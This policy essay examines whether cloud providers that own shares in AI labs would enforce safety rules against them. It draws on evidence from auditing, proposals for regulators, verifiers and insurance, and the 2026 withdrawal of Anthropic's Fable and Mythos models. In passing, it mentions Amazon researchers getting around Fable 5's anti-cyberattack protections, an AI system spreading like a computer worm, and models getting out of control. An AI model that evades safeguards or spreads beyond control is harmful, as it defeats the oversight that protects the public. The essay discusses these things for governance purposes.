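Their measure of dependence has a serious weakness, however. They had no data on fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales. Suppose an office has two clients, one with sales of $100 million and the other with sales of $10 billion. The larger client has a hundred times the sales but makes up only 58% of the office's total on this scale. The researchers chose the logarithm because it tracks audit fees closely, and fees do rise more slowly than sales, but probably not that slowly. The measure may reflect how many clients an office has more than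 how much it depends on a very large one.

Later research partly supports them. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting on clients who were large relative to the office. But *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found that larger offices issued more going-concern warnings and allowed less manipulation of profits, after controlling for each client's relative size. Larger offices may have more expertise, or they may find it easier to upset a client. If the second explanation is right, financial dependence on clients does some harm to audit quality.

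OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the September 2026 quarter. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI seems to matter about as much to Microsoft as a whole as a typical client mattered to a local audit office. Microsoft has much less to fear from lawsuits, though. Investors who rely on a false audit have an established way to sue the auditor, while someone harmed by an AI model would struggle to hold liable the company that rented out the chips.

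### Arthur Andersen lost its reputation too late

One of the five firms was Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, a little over half of that for work other than the audit. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the older theory Andersen could easily have afforded to be strict and risk losing the fees. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

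Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. The rating agencies had kept its debt at investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

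Andersen's punishment was about as harsh as it could be, but it came after Enron's investors had lost their money, and the threat of it had not deterred the people handling Enron's audit. Before Enron collapsed, Reynolds and Francis had explained in a footnote that a local office keeps most of the benefit of pleasing a big client, while the whole firm bears the damage from a scandal. They thought profit-sharing and firm-wide rules on risky clients kept this problem under control, and their results suggest that on average these measures did.

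However, *Does Size Matter?* reports an average across thousands of companies, and auditors could be a little too strict with most of them and still miss a fraud like Enron's. *Intermediaries Revisited* points out that businesses that sell their approval should in theory be almost infallible, because they need people to keep trusting them, but even the most established have repeatedly faced accusations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion. One missed violation in frontier AI could be catastrophic, so a checker that is reliable on average isn't very reassuring.

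### Auditors may not own their clients

American securities rules don't treat an accounting firm as independent if it directly owns any shares in a company it audits, whatever its reputation. The same applies if the people who work on the audit or their immediate families own shares directly. A firm in Microsoft's position would therefore have to sell its entire 25% stake before it could audit OpenAI.

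Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian standard that suggested an audit office should get no more than 15% of its fees from one client. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. It also created a body that can investigate and fine audit firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted companies to have to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

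It's hard to tell how much good the ban on shareholdings has done. Because it applies to every auditor of a listed company, researchers can't compare auditors who legally own their clients' shares with auditors who don't.

Accountants haven't always obeyed the ban on investing in the companies they audit. In January 2000, a consultant's report for the SEC listed 8,064 violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Nearly half the firm's American partners admitted to at least one. The violations show how easily people end up with forbidden investments, but not whether anyone audited a client less strictly as a result. The case for the ban depends more on common sense than on measured effects.

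Auditors can lose a fee by upsetting a client. Common sense suggests that owning shares in the client would give them another reason to avoid publishing bad news, because the shares could lose value even if the client stayed. In the earlier example of a one-month suspension, Microsoft lost far more on its stake in OpenAI than from the lost business. Nearly all the research on auditors and rating agencies is about fees, so it mostly tests the smaller of Microsoft's two conflicts.

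### How far the comparison goes

Auditors and rating agencies sell opinions, which are worth little if nobody believes them, and this is the main reason to expect reputation to keep them honest. Azure would work just as well if Microsoft ignored a lab's violations, so most customers would have no reason to leave. Evidence that reputation restrains accountants is therefore weaker support for trusting cloud companies than it first appears. The evidence that money biases checkers probably applies to cloud companies quite well.

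Cloud companies do have one advantage over auditors in that they can stop a lab's work, while an auditor who finds a problem can only refuse to approve the accounts.

| Difference | Auditors and rating agencies | Cloud providers | Likely effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the customer | Banned for US auditors | Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic | Much weaker, since bad news about a lab costs the provider money directly |
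| What they sell | An opinion that others must trust | Computing power that works whether or not anyone trusts the provider | Weaker, since a lenient provider may lose few customers |
| Number of such customers | Often hundreds or thousands | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | Weaker, since each is hard to replace and outsiders have too few cases to spot a pattern |
| View of violations | Auditors can examine the books, and rating agencies often see private information | Usage records, but usually not safety tests or training data | Weaker for skipped tests, but not for undeclared training runs |
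| Power to stop misconduct | Can refuse approval or give a poor rating | Can shut off the machines | Stronger, unless the lab can move the work elsewhere |

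## Public oversight that would bind the providers

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them, and the factories polluted less because a regulator acted on the reports. A government could use the same approach with cloud companies. A public body would decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule, and Microsoft would only carry out the decision.

### Who decides and who sees

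Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could help enforce regulators' rulings, for instance by refusing compute to a developer that was denied a licence. They want formal rules on when a developer can have compute at a given scale, and a way for developers to appeal.

A public order to suspend OpenAI for a month would bring *q*, the chance that Microsoft is caught if it disobeys, close to 1. It would also give investors and OpenAI less reason to blame Microsoft for the suspension. If *q* were 1 and nobody blamed Microsoft, obeying would lose it only the month's margin, so any penalty above $1.7 billion would make obeying the better choice. When Microsoft had to make the decision itself, with a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty had to exceed $66 billion.

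The objection to relying on a regulator is that it may learn of a violation too late. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have independent verifiers report on the biggest labs at least every six months. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two reports. A cloud provider's meters would show the run on its first day.

Providers may also be the first to notice harm in progress. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Microsoft should not have to wait for a hearing before shutting down such a system.

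These two views can be combined. The provider could measure usage and report it automatically, the public body could interpret the data, and the provider could keep a narrow power to pause a job for a day or two in an emergency. Usage data wouldn't reveal a skipped safety test, however, so someone else would have to check for that.

### Raising the chance of being caught

A fixed reporting threshold takes away some of the provider's discretion. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a threshold based on total operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it already bills. The rule could also fix the assumed efficiency of the chips at, say, 40%, so that nobody could get below the threshold by assuming 35%. Egan and Heim want the government to revise the threshold regularly as training methods improve,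 which seems right, as long as providers can't revise it themselves.

The timing of a report matters as much as the compute threshold. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second would not pass 10²⁶ operations until day 58 of a 90-day run. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total, partly to catch labs that split a run between providers. A rule could therefore require a report as soon as a customer reserves enough chips to pass the threshold within 90 days, so that the regulator learns of the run before it begins.

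Sending raw figures straight to the government keeps down *D*, the fall in the lab's value, and also avoids false reports from software that classifies workloads. Heim and colleagues cite software that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are reportable, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. The software would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly.

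Spot checks raise *q* directly. Heim and colleagues propose them for providers, along with a registry of advanced chips that would make it harder to hide a cluster. If a provider files monthly reports and inspectors recheck a random 20% of them, a lie kept up throughout a 90-day training run would appear in three reports, and inspectors would have a 49% chance of rechecking at least one. That is a strong deterrent for a small inspection budget, though it assumes that inspectors can read the meters independently and would recognise a false figure.

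Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors miss, such as a manager telling engineers not to look at a customer's usage. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme, particularly for providers with close ties to a lab. In the OpenAI example, raising the chance of being caught from 10% to 50% reduces the necessary penalty from $329 billion to $66 billion. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it wasn't written for cloud engineers who notice something odd about a customer.

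### Changing what the provider stands to lose

Licensing increases *P*, the penalty for failing to act. Heim and colleagues suggest that large compute providers might need a licence, as operators of critical infrastructure do in other industries, and that providers might have to follow the rules to keep their licence or to keep buying the best chips.

Taking away Microsoft's licence to run Azure would cost it far more than any fine. It would also cut off hospitals and banks, so Microsoft could reasonably doubt that a regulator would do it. A regulator could more credibly threaten a smaller sanction, which is to refuse to license a provider's next large AI data centre until it had fixed its reporting. That would hurt a company short of capacity without taking any customer offline.

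Fines work better when they are tied to what the provider earns from the lab. A provider that defied an order to stop serving a lab could forfeit all the rent it earned from that lab in the meantime. Microsoft would forfeit about $3.3 billion a month for continuing to serve OpenAI, twice the margin it would lose by obeying. The fine would grow with the contract, so nobody would have to argue about its size.

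Legal protection could lower a provider's expected cost of suspending a lab. The inequality left out the damages a provider might owe for a wrongful suspension. A month without sales would cost OpenAI about $4.2 billion. If Microsoft saw a 30% chance of having to pay that, its expected cost would be nearly $1.3 billion, on top of the lost rent. American law already protects banks from customers who sue over reports of suspicious activity, and a similar rule could protect a cloud company that reports a lab in good faith or obeys an official order.

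That protection shouldn't cover every suspension a provider calls a safety measure, because Google could then use it to cut off Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Limiting it to reports, official orders and very short emergency pauses would make such misuse harder.

### Existing fines are much too small

The maximum fines in the best-known frontier AI laws look trivial compared with the sums in the worked example. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

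The EU's AI Act differs in that its fines depend on a company's size. The table assumes a company with Microsoft's fiscal 2026 revenue of $331.8 billion and a violation that lasts 30 days. The last column compares the fine with the $66 billion that Microsoft would have to face before choosing to suspend OpenAI.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount in the example | Share of $66bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m | 0.002% |
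| RAISE Act | $3m for a repeat violation | $3m | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $10bn | 15% |
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher | $23bn | 35% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary duties | $1m per violation per day | $30m | 0.05% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10m per violation per day | $300m | 0.5% |

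A European-scale fine of $10 billion could change Microsoft's behaviour in the milder versions of the example, such as the one where OpenAI makes up the lost month and its value falls by only 1%. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act don't apply to a company as a seller of computing power, so Microsoft could face the European fine over its own models but not over what OpenAI trains on Azure.

The FRONTIER Act might reach providers in another way. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order would bind anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer. The wording resembles the federal court rule on who must obey an injunction. That clause doesn't mention cloud companies, but one that kept supplying chips for a suspended training run would have trouble arguing that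 it wasn't participating.

Even if the fine for breaking such an order applied to the provider too, it would be small compared with the provider's earnings. In the example, Microsoft's margin on OpenAI's business is roughly $55 million a day, more than five times the $10 million daily fine. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), wilful violations would also be criminal. That threat is probably stronger, because an executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

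The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Its sponsors also want to stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for safety reporting, outside audits and incident reports, so the bill could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state law on who may rent a large cluster might survive, because its duties would fall on data centres rather than developers.

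### California's attempt to regulate the data centre

California nearly passed such a law in 2024. SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, was mostly about developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for
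- assess whether it meant to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment each time it came back for that much compute
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but didn't say when they had to do it. A provider could have built that capability, tested it every year and never used it. In practice, a court would probably have decided, because the attorney general could have asked for an injunction. That is close to the model in which someone else decides and the provider obeys, though a court case against OpenAI could easily take longer than a training run.

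The penalties for operators were also small. An operator could have been fined $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to $10 million for a set of related violations. A developer could have been fined much more, up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, for a first violation that caused serious harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that after amendments its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He didn't single out the duties on data centres, but Wiener left them out of SB 53, the bill he brought a year later and Newsom signed.

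It is a pity that the requirements to identify very large customers and keep records on them disappeared with so little argument. They applied to only a handful of customers and would have cost the cloud companies almost nothing, and California would now have two years of experience with them.

### Who should check the labs

If providers can't see whether a lab has run its safety tests, someone has to inspect the lab. The leading proposal is for governments to license private companies, usually called independent verification organisations, to do this. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed an early version called "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster.

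The idea has moved quickly into law. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay in AI Frontiers, reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this year.

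The FRONTIER Act would require every lab with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would send each report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't ask for a more favorable draft. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. A separate auditor would check each year whether the lab had followed its own safety plan. Neither the auditor nor the lab could have a financial interest in the other, so Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, couldn't audit it.

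But the lab would still choose and pay its verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's essay calls this a key design flaw, because a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings suggests that this worry is well founded. Some proposals would be weaker still. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan for letting developers hire an outside auditor that has no government licence. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, so its criticism is to be expected, but OpenAI's plan does lack a licensing requirement.

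The bill does include one part of the Gujarat reform. The government could order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence if a lab the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

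The bill goes the wrong way on liability, however. It would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Fear of lawsuits was the best explanation for why American accountants were strict with their biggest clients, and the bill would remove that fear for verifiers. Without any protection, a small verifier might refuse the work because it could never pay for a catastrophe. A limit on damages would address that problem while keeping verifiers liable for carelessness.

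A stronger rule would have labs pay into a common fund, which the regulator would use to pay verifiers it assigned at random. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. The money wouldn't be hard to raise. A levy of 0.1% on what OpenAI paid Microsoft in fiscal 2026 would have raised about $24 million, and Microsoft could have collected it along with those payments.

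With only four or five verifiers and a similar number of labs, random assignment can't do everything it did in Gujarat. A verifier would soon be assigned to the same lab again, and its staff might hope for jobs there. Most importantly, though, the lab still couldn't fire the verifier for a bad report.

Verifiers would also make the cloud provider's job simpler. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask for proof that a customer had the right approvals before releasing the chips. Microsoft can't tell whether OpenAI skipped a test or tested a model properly, but it could check for a valid certificate and withhold the chips if the certificate was missing or expired.

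### Insurers have money at stake, up to a point

The Institute for Law & AI would rather make labs buy liability insurance. An insurer that approves a careless lab loses its own money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to inspect the lab and charge more for bad practice. The institute points out that a fireproof house also protects the neighbours, which benefits a company insuring the whole street but earns the homeowner nothing. Similarly, an insurer covering several labs would care if an accident at one led to claims against the others.

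Insurance has the same limit as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, because the insurer can lose far less than a disaster could cost everyone else. Suppose a lab must carry $10 billion of cover and skips a test, adding a 2% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The insurer's expected loss rises by $200 million, which is a strong reason to insist on the test, but the expected harm to everyone else rises by about $200 billion. If the test would cost the lab $1 billion in delays, the lab might pay an extra $200 million in premiums and skip it. The government would still need a rule for the worst risks.

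Insurers may not want the business either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk rather than reducing it.

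Those problems mainly concern the thousands of businesses that use AI. An insurer covering three or four labs could demand much better access, but it would have almost no past disasters from which to calculate a premium, so it would probably rely on the same verifiers.

### When the government acted by itself

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models after a warning from Amazon. It did this without a licensing law, a verifier or an order to any cloud company. Fable 5, released on June 9, was a version of the more dangerous Mythos model with added protections against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers had found a way around those protections.

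Accounts differ on how the government heard about it. Nolan reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on June 11 during a call with the White House about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a source who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If the second account is right, Amazon's report was less voluntary than it first appears. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

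At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor and that other models could do the same things. Around 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

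That took nine hours from the ultimatum, whereas Microsoft had needed 50 days to act against Unit 8200. The case shows that governments can sometimes police AI quickly, although a warning from a well-connected cloud company clearly helped.

The legal basis was much weaker. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a power to put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

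Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had told companies the opposite in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

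Anthropic obeyed the letter anyway. It faced the threat of civil and criminal penalties, and a company preparing to list its shares can't easily spend a year in court with its best products in dispute. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore work as well as a sound one in the short run, which is useful in a real emergency but otherwise dangerous.

Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't clear why officials had changed their minds. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

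### Safety or a grudge

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, so many people suspected a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and argues that officials used the law to hurt a company they disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, which made that suspicion hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's findings, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

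Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a different account from one official, who blamed the controls on Anthropic's careless reaction to the warning. Anthropic and the government had also quarrelled earlier about safety itself. According to Nolan, Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the 111 on a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

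Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported. This is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the launch, while it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply after its model was already out. The companies' relations with the White House very likely contributed to that difference.

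The government has since written a framework for deciding which models need review, but hasn't published it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the arrangement as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A cloud company told to enforce rules like these couldn't tell whether an order was proper or a political favour.

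The FRONTIER Act would fix much of this. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each emergency order and what the lab must do to end it. A first order would expire after 45 days. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials couldn't use other powers to restrict a model on the same grounds. But the June controls lasted only 18 days, so a Secretary with a grudge could do as much damage under a single 45-day order, and the hearing might come too late to prevent it.

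### The government wants the labs to grow too

Moving decisions from Microsoft to the government replaces one conflict of interest with another. The government wants American labs to stay ahead of China, buys their products for its armed forces, and collects taxes from an industry that now supports much of the stock market. None of this is improper, but an official deciding whether to halt OpenAI's next model would feel some of the same pressure as a Microsoft executive.

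The Commerce Department has this problem acutely because promoting American business is its main job. Heim and colleagues nevertheless recommend putting AI oversight there, arguing that having one department handle both the industry's opportunities and its risks should lead to a more proportionate approach. The record of the US Atomic Energy Commission gives some reason to doubt this. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety.

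The FRONTIER Act would also rely on the Commerce Department. It would create an under secretary for AI security, but the Secretary could issue or refuse an emergency order without that official's agreement. A lab could challenge an order in court, but because the bill says that the Secretary "may" act, the public would have no obvious way to challenge a Secretary who received a verifier's warning and did nothing. Congress could narrow that gap by requiring the Secretary to answer every warning in writing within a few days.

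The bill would also give state attorneys general a role in oversight. They could sign up to receive the verifiers' reports and could sue a lab for breaking its reporting and verification duties, even if the federal government chose not to. They couldn't order an emergency suspension themselves, but a Secretary who ignored a serious warning would know that officials in several states, some from the other party, might have read the same report.

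## Disclosure, competition law and limits on ownership

A regulator can make a cloud provider act against its own interests. A government could also change those interests by making the provider disclose, loosen or give up its ties to a lab. The mildest option is to require the provider to publish a few figures, and the strongest is to ban it from owning any part of a lab it has to police. Separate internal teams, limits on contracts and caps on shareholdings fall in between.

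Competition authorities have learned more about these ties than most outsiders because they can demand confidential documents. No authority has made a cloud company sell its shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the competition authorities decided

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over documents for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

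The staff found that the cloud companies had gained more than shares. At least one could advise a lab's leaders, and at least one got advance notice of important decisions. Some contracts restricted a lab's use of other clouds. The staff also worried that a provider with a stake in one lab might limit the computing power it sold to that lab's rivals.

The report came out three days before President Biden left office. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) supported only part of the report and stressed AI's potential to increase economic growth. President Trump made Ferguson the commission's chairman that week.

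In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's commercial policy. The target must also have enough UK sales, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA assesses whether a deal harms competition only if the deal meets both conditions, and none of the three partnerships did.

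- **Amazon and Anthropic.** In September 2024 the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK sales didn't exceed the £70 million threshold and that the companies didn't meet the 25% test. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence.
- **Google and Anthropic.** Two months later the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found no material influence. Google's shares carried no votes, other investors had similar rights to consult Anthropic's managers, and Anthropic bought computing power from more than one supplier.
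- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** In March 2025 the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019. It was too late to review that, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had since gained the power to decide OpenAI's policy, and concluded that it hadn't.

The Amazon case would probably go further today. Parliament has raised the sales threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic earned $16.3 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, so even a tiny British share of those sales would exceed it. The CMA would still have to find that Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

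The Microsoft case was the closest. The CMA opened it three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, because Microsoft's part in his return suggested that it might control OpenAI. The documents showed that Microsoft was an influential ally but did not direct events. OpenAI told Microsoft about the dismissal less than an hour before announcing it, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition to bring Altman back.

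The European Commission reached a similar result in June 2024, when it decided that Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control of OpenAI and so EU merger rules didn't apply. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should have extra duties under the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the market power of big platforms.

American authorities have since turned to other matters. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over potential harm to consumers. A tougher line on ownership looks unlikely under this administration. *Paving the way for job losses* (MacFarlane, 2026) describes a report in which Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee counted 30 mergers worth more than $10 billion each in 2025, well above the number in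 any year from 2022 to 2024. The Democrats blame "minimal review" by the Justice Department, but they have an obvious interest in saying so, and a busy year for mergers doesn't prove that enforcement was lax.

### Why a lawful partnership can still weaken enforcement

Merger law covers influence and competition, but a provider's willingness to enforce a safety rule depends largely on what it would lose by doing so. The CMA cleared Google's stake in Anthropic partly because the shares carry no votes, but Google would still lose money if their price fell. If Google suspended Anthropic and the lab's value fell by a tenth from June's $965 billion, Google would lose about $13 billion on its shares, assuming it holds the 13.7% that Anthropic projects.

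Competition policy can even make enforcement harder. The CMA found that supplying OpenAI's computing power gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on OpenAI, and that this leverage may have shrunk once OpenAI could buy elsewhere. Less leverage is good for competition, but it also makes Microsoft less able to enforce safety rules. The CMA's evidence also suggests that Microsoft used its influence to bring OpenAI's plans into line with its own commercial aims.

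The CMA has no power to block a partnership on the grounds that it would make a cloud company lenient in enforcing safety rules, so none of this is a criticism of the CMA. But a finding that a deal is lawful is very little evidence of whether the provider would enforce a safety rule.

### Publishing what the labs pay

Lee wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make cloud companies publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from businesses in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes. Lee thinks the SEC could do this under its existing powers. The disclosure is meant to show investors how much of the demand for computing the cloud companies are funding themselves. It would also give a rough idea of how much a provider depends financially on the labs it partly owns.

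Microsoft already discloses more than Lee's rule would require in one respect. In 2026 it began publishing the dollar amount it earns from OpenAI, while Lee's percentage would combine that money with payments from Anthropic, in which Microsoft also owns shares. Amazon and Google publish nothing comparable, but Lee's rule would require them to publish the percentage.

Anthropic and OpenAI could together pay Amazon very roughly $28 billion a year, or 15% of its cloud division's current annual sales, if Anthropic spread its $110 billion commitment over ten years and OpenAI spread its $138 billion commitment over eight.

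It is less clear who would act on the figure. Investors might decide that Amazon's growth was riskier than it looked, but they would be unlikely to want it to suspend a customer that supplied so much of its revenue. The SEC checks whether companies' disclosures are accurate and has no role in AI safety. Lee also wants the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to spot risks to the financial system, to test what would happen if one of these companies got into trouble. That seems sensible, but a council worried about markets might be especially reluctant to see OpenAI suspended.

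杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, reports that on October 27 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Anthropic about its planned stock-market listing. She asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing tie to it. The same day, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies to list known incidents in which a model got out of control or someone bypassed its safeguards. They also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

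Neither letter creates a legal duty, but together they ask for two figures that outsiders need to judge a provider, which are how much money is at stake and how many violations it had a chance to act on. A regulator could also act on the financial figure by inspecting a provider more often once a single lab supplied, say, 10% of its cloud revenue.

Disclosure should also cover the terms of the deals. In October 2022, Google signed a side letter with Anthropic that let Google, among other things, consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues. The CMA learned of those rights 18 months later, in April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon's investment. If a competition authority can miss such a document for that long, a safety regulator has little chance of finding out whether a contract lets a provider suspend a lab.

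### Separate teams

A provider could keep its financial ties to a lab but have a compliance team, rather than the people who profit most from those ties, decide whether the lab has broken a rule. The team would report to a board committee instead of the cloud division, and its pay wouldn't depend on cloud sales or the value of the provider's stake in the lab.

One provider has already claimed a separation of roughly this kind, saying publicly that one team had decided to invest in its partner lab and another had negotiated the lab's cloud spending. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that more than one company saw the investment and the cloud spending as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

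The provider's claim may have been literally true, since two teams can negotiate separately while their bosses treat the result as one deal. A compliance team at Microsoft could likewise write an honest report about OpenAI, but the chief executive would still know that acting on it might cost shareholders $32.9 billion. Separate teams are cheap and probably make it harder to hide a violation, so they are worth having, but they are much less useful for the decision to suspend.

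### Limits on contracts, votes and information

A government could ban providers from making an investment conditional on cloud purchases. A lab could then take Amazon's money and spend it on Google's cloud. Competition authorities like the idea because it would make the lab less dependent on any one cloud, but for the same reason it does little to help enforce safety rules.

Some restrictive terms might help with safety. According to the FTC, at least one lab effectively couldn't offer a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. If the cloud provider had found a serious flaw and refused to host the model, its refusal might have delayed the lab's own release too. By contrast, when Microsoft kept Grok 4 off Azure for weeks, xAI went on offering it to the public. The clause the FTC described was meant to protect the provider's sales, and nobody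 seems to have used it for safety. A government that banned it could require a safety clause in its place.

Limits on voting rights would achieve very little. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic already have almost no votes. Taking votes away from a provider would not change how much money it loses by enforcing safety rules, and would remove one way for it to ask a lab to be more careful.

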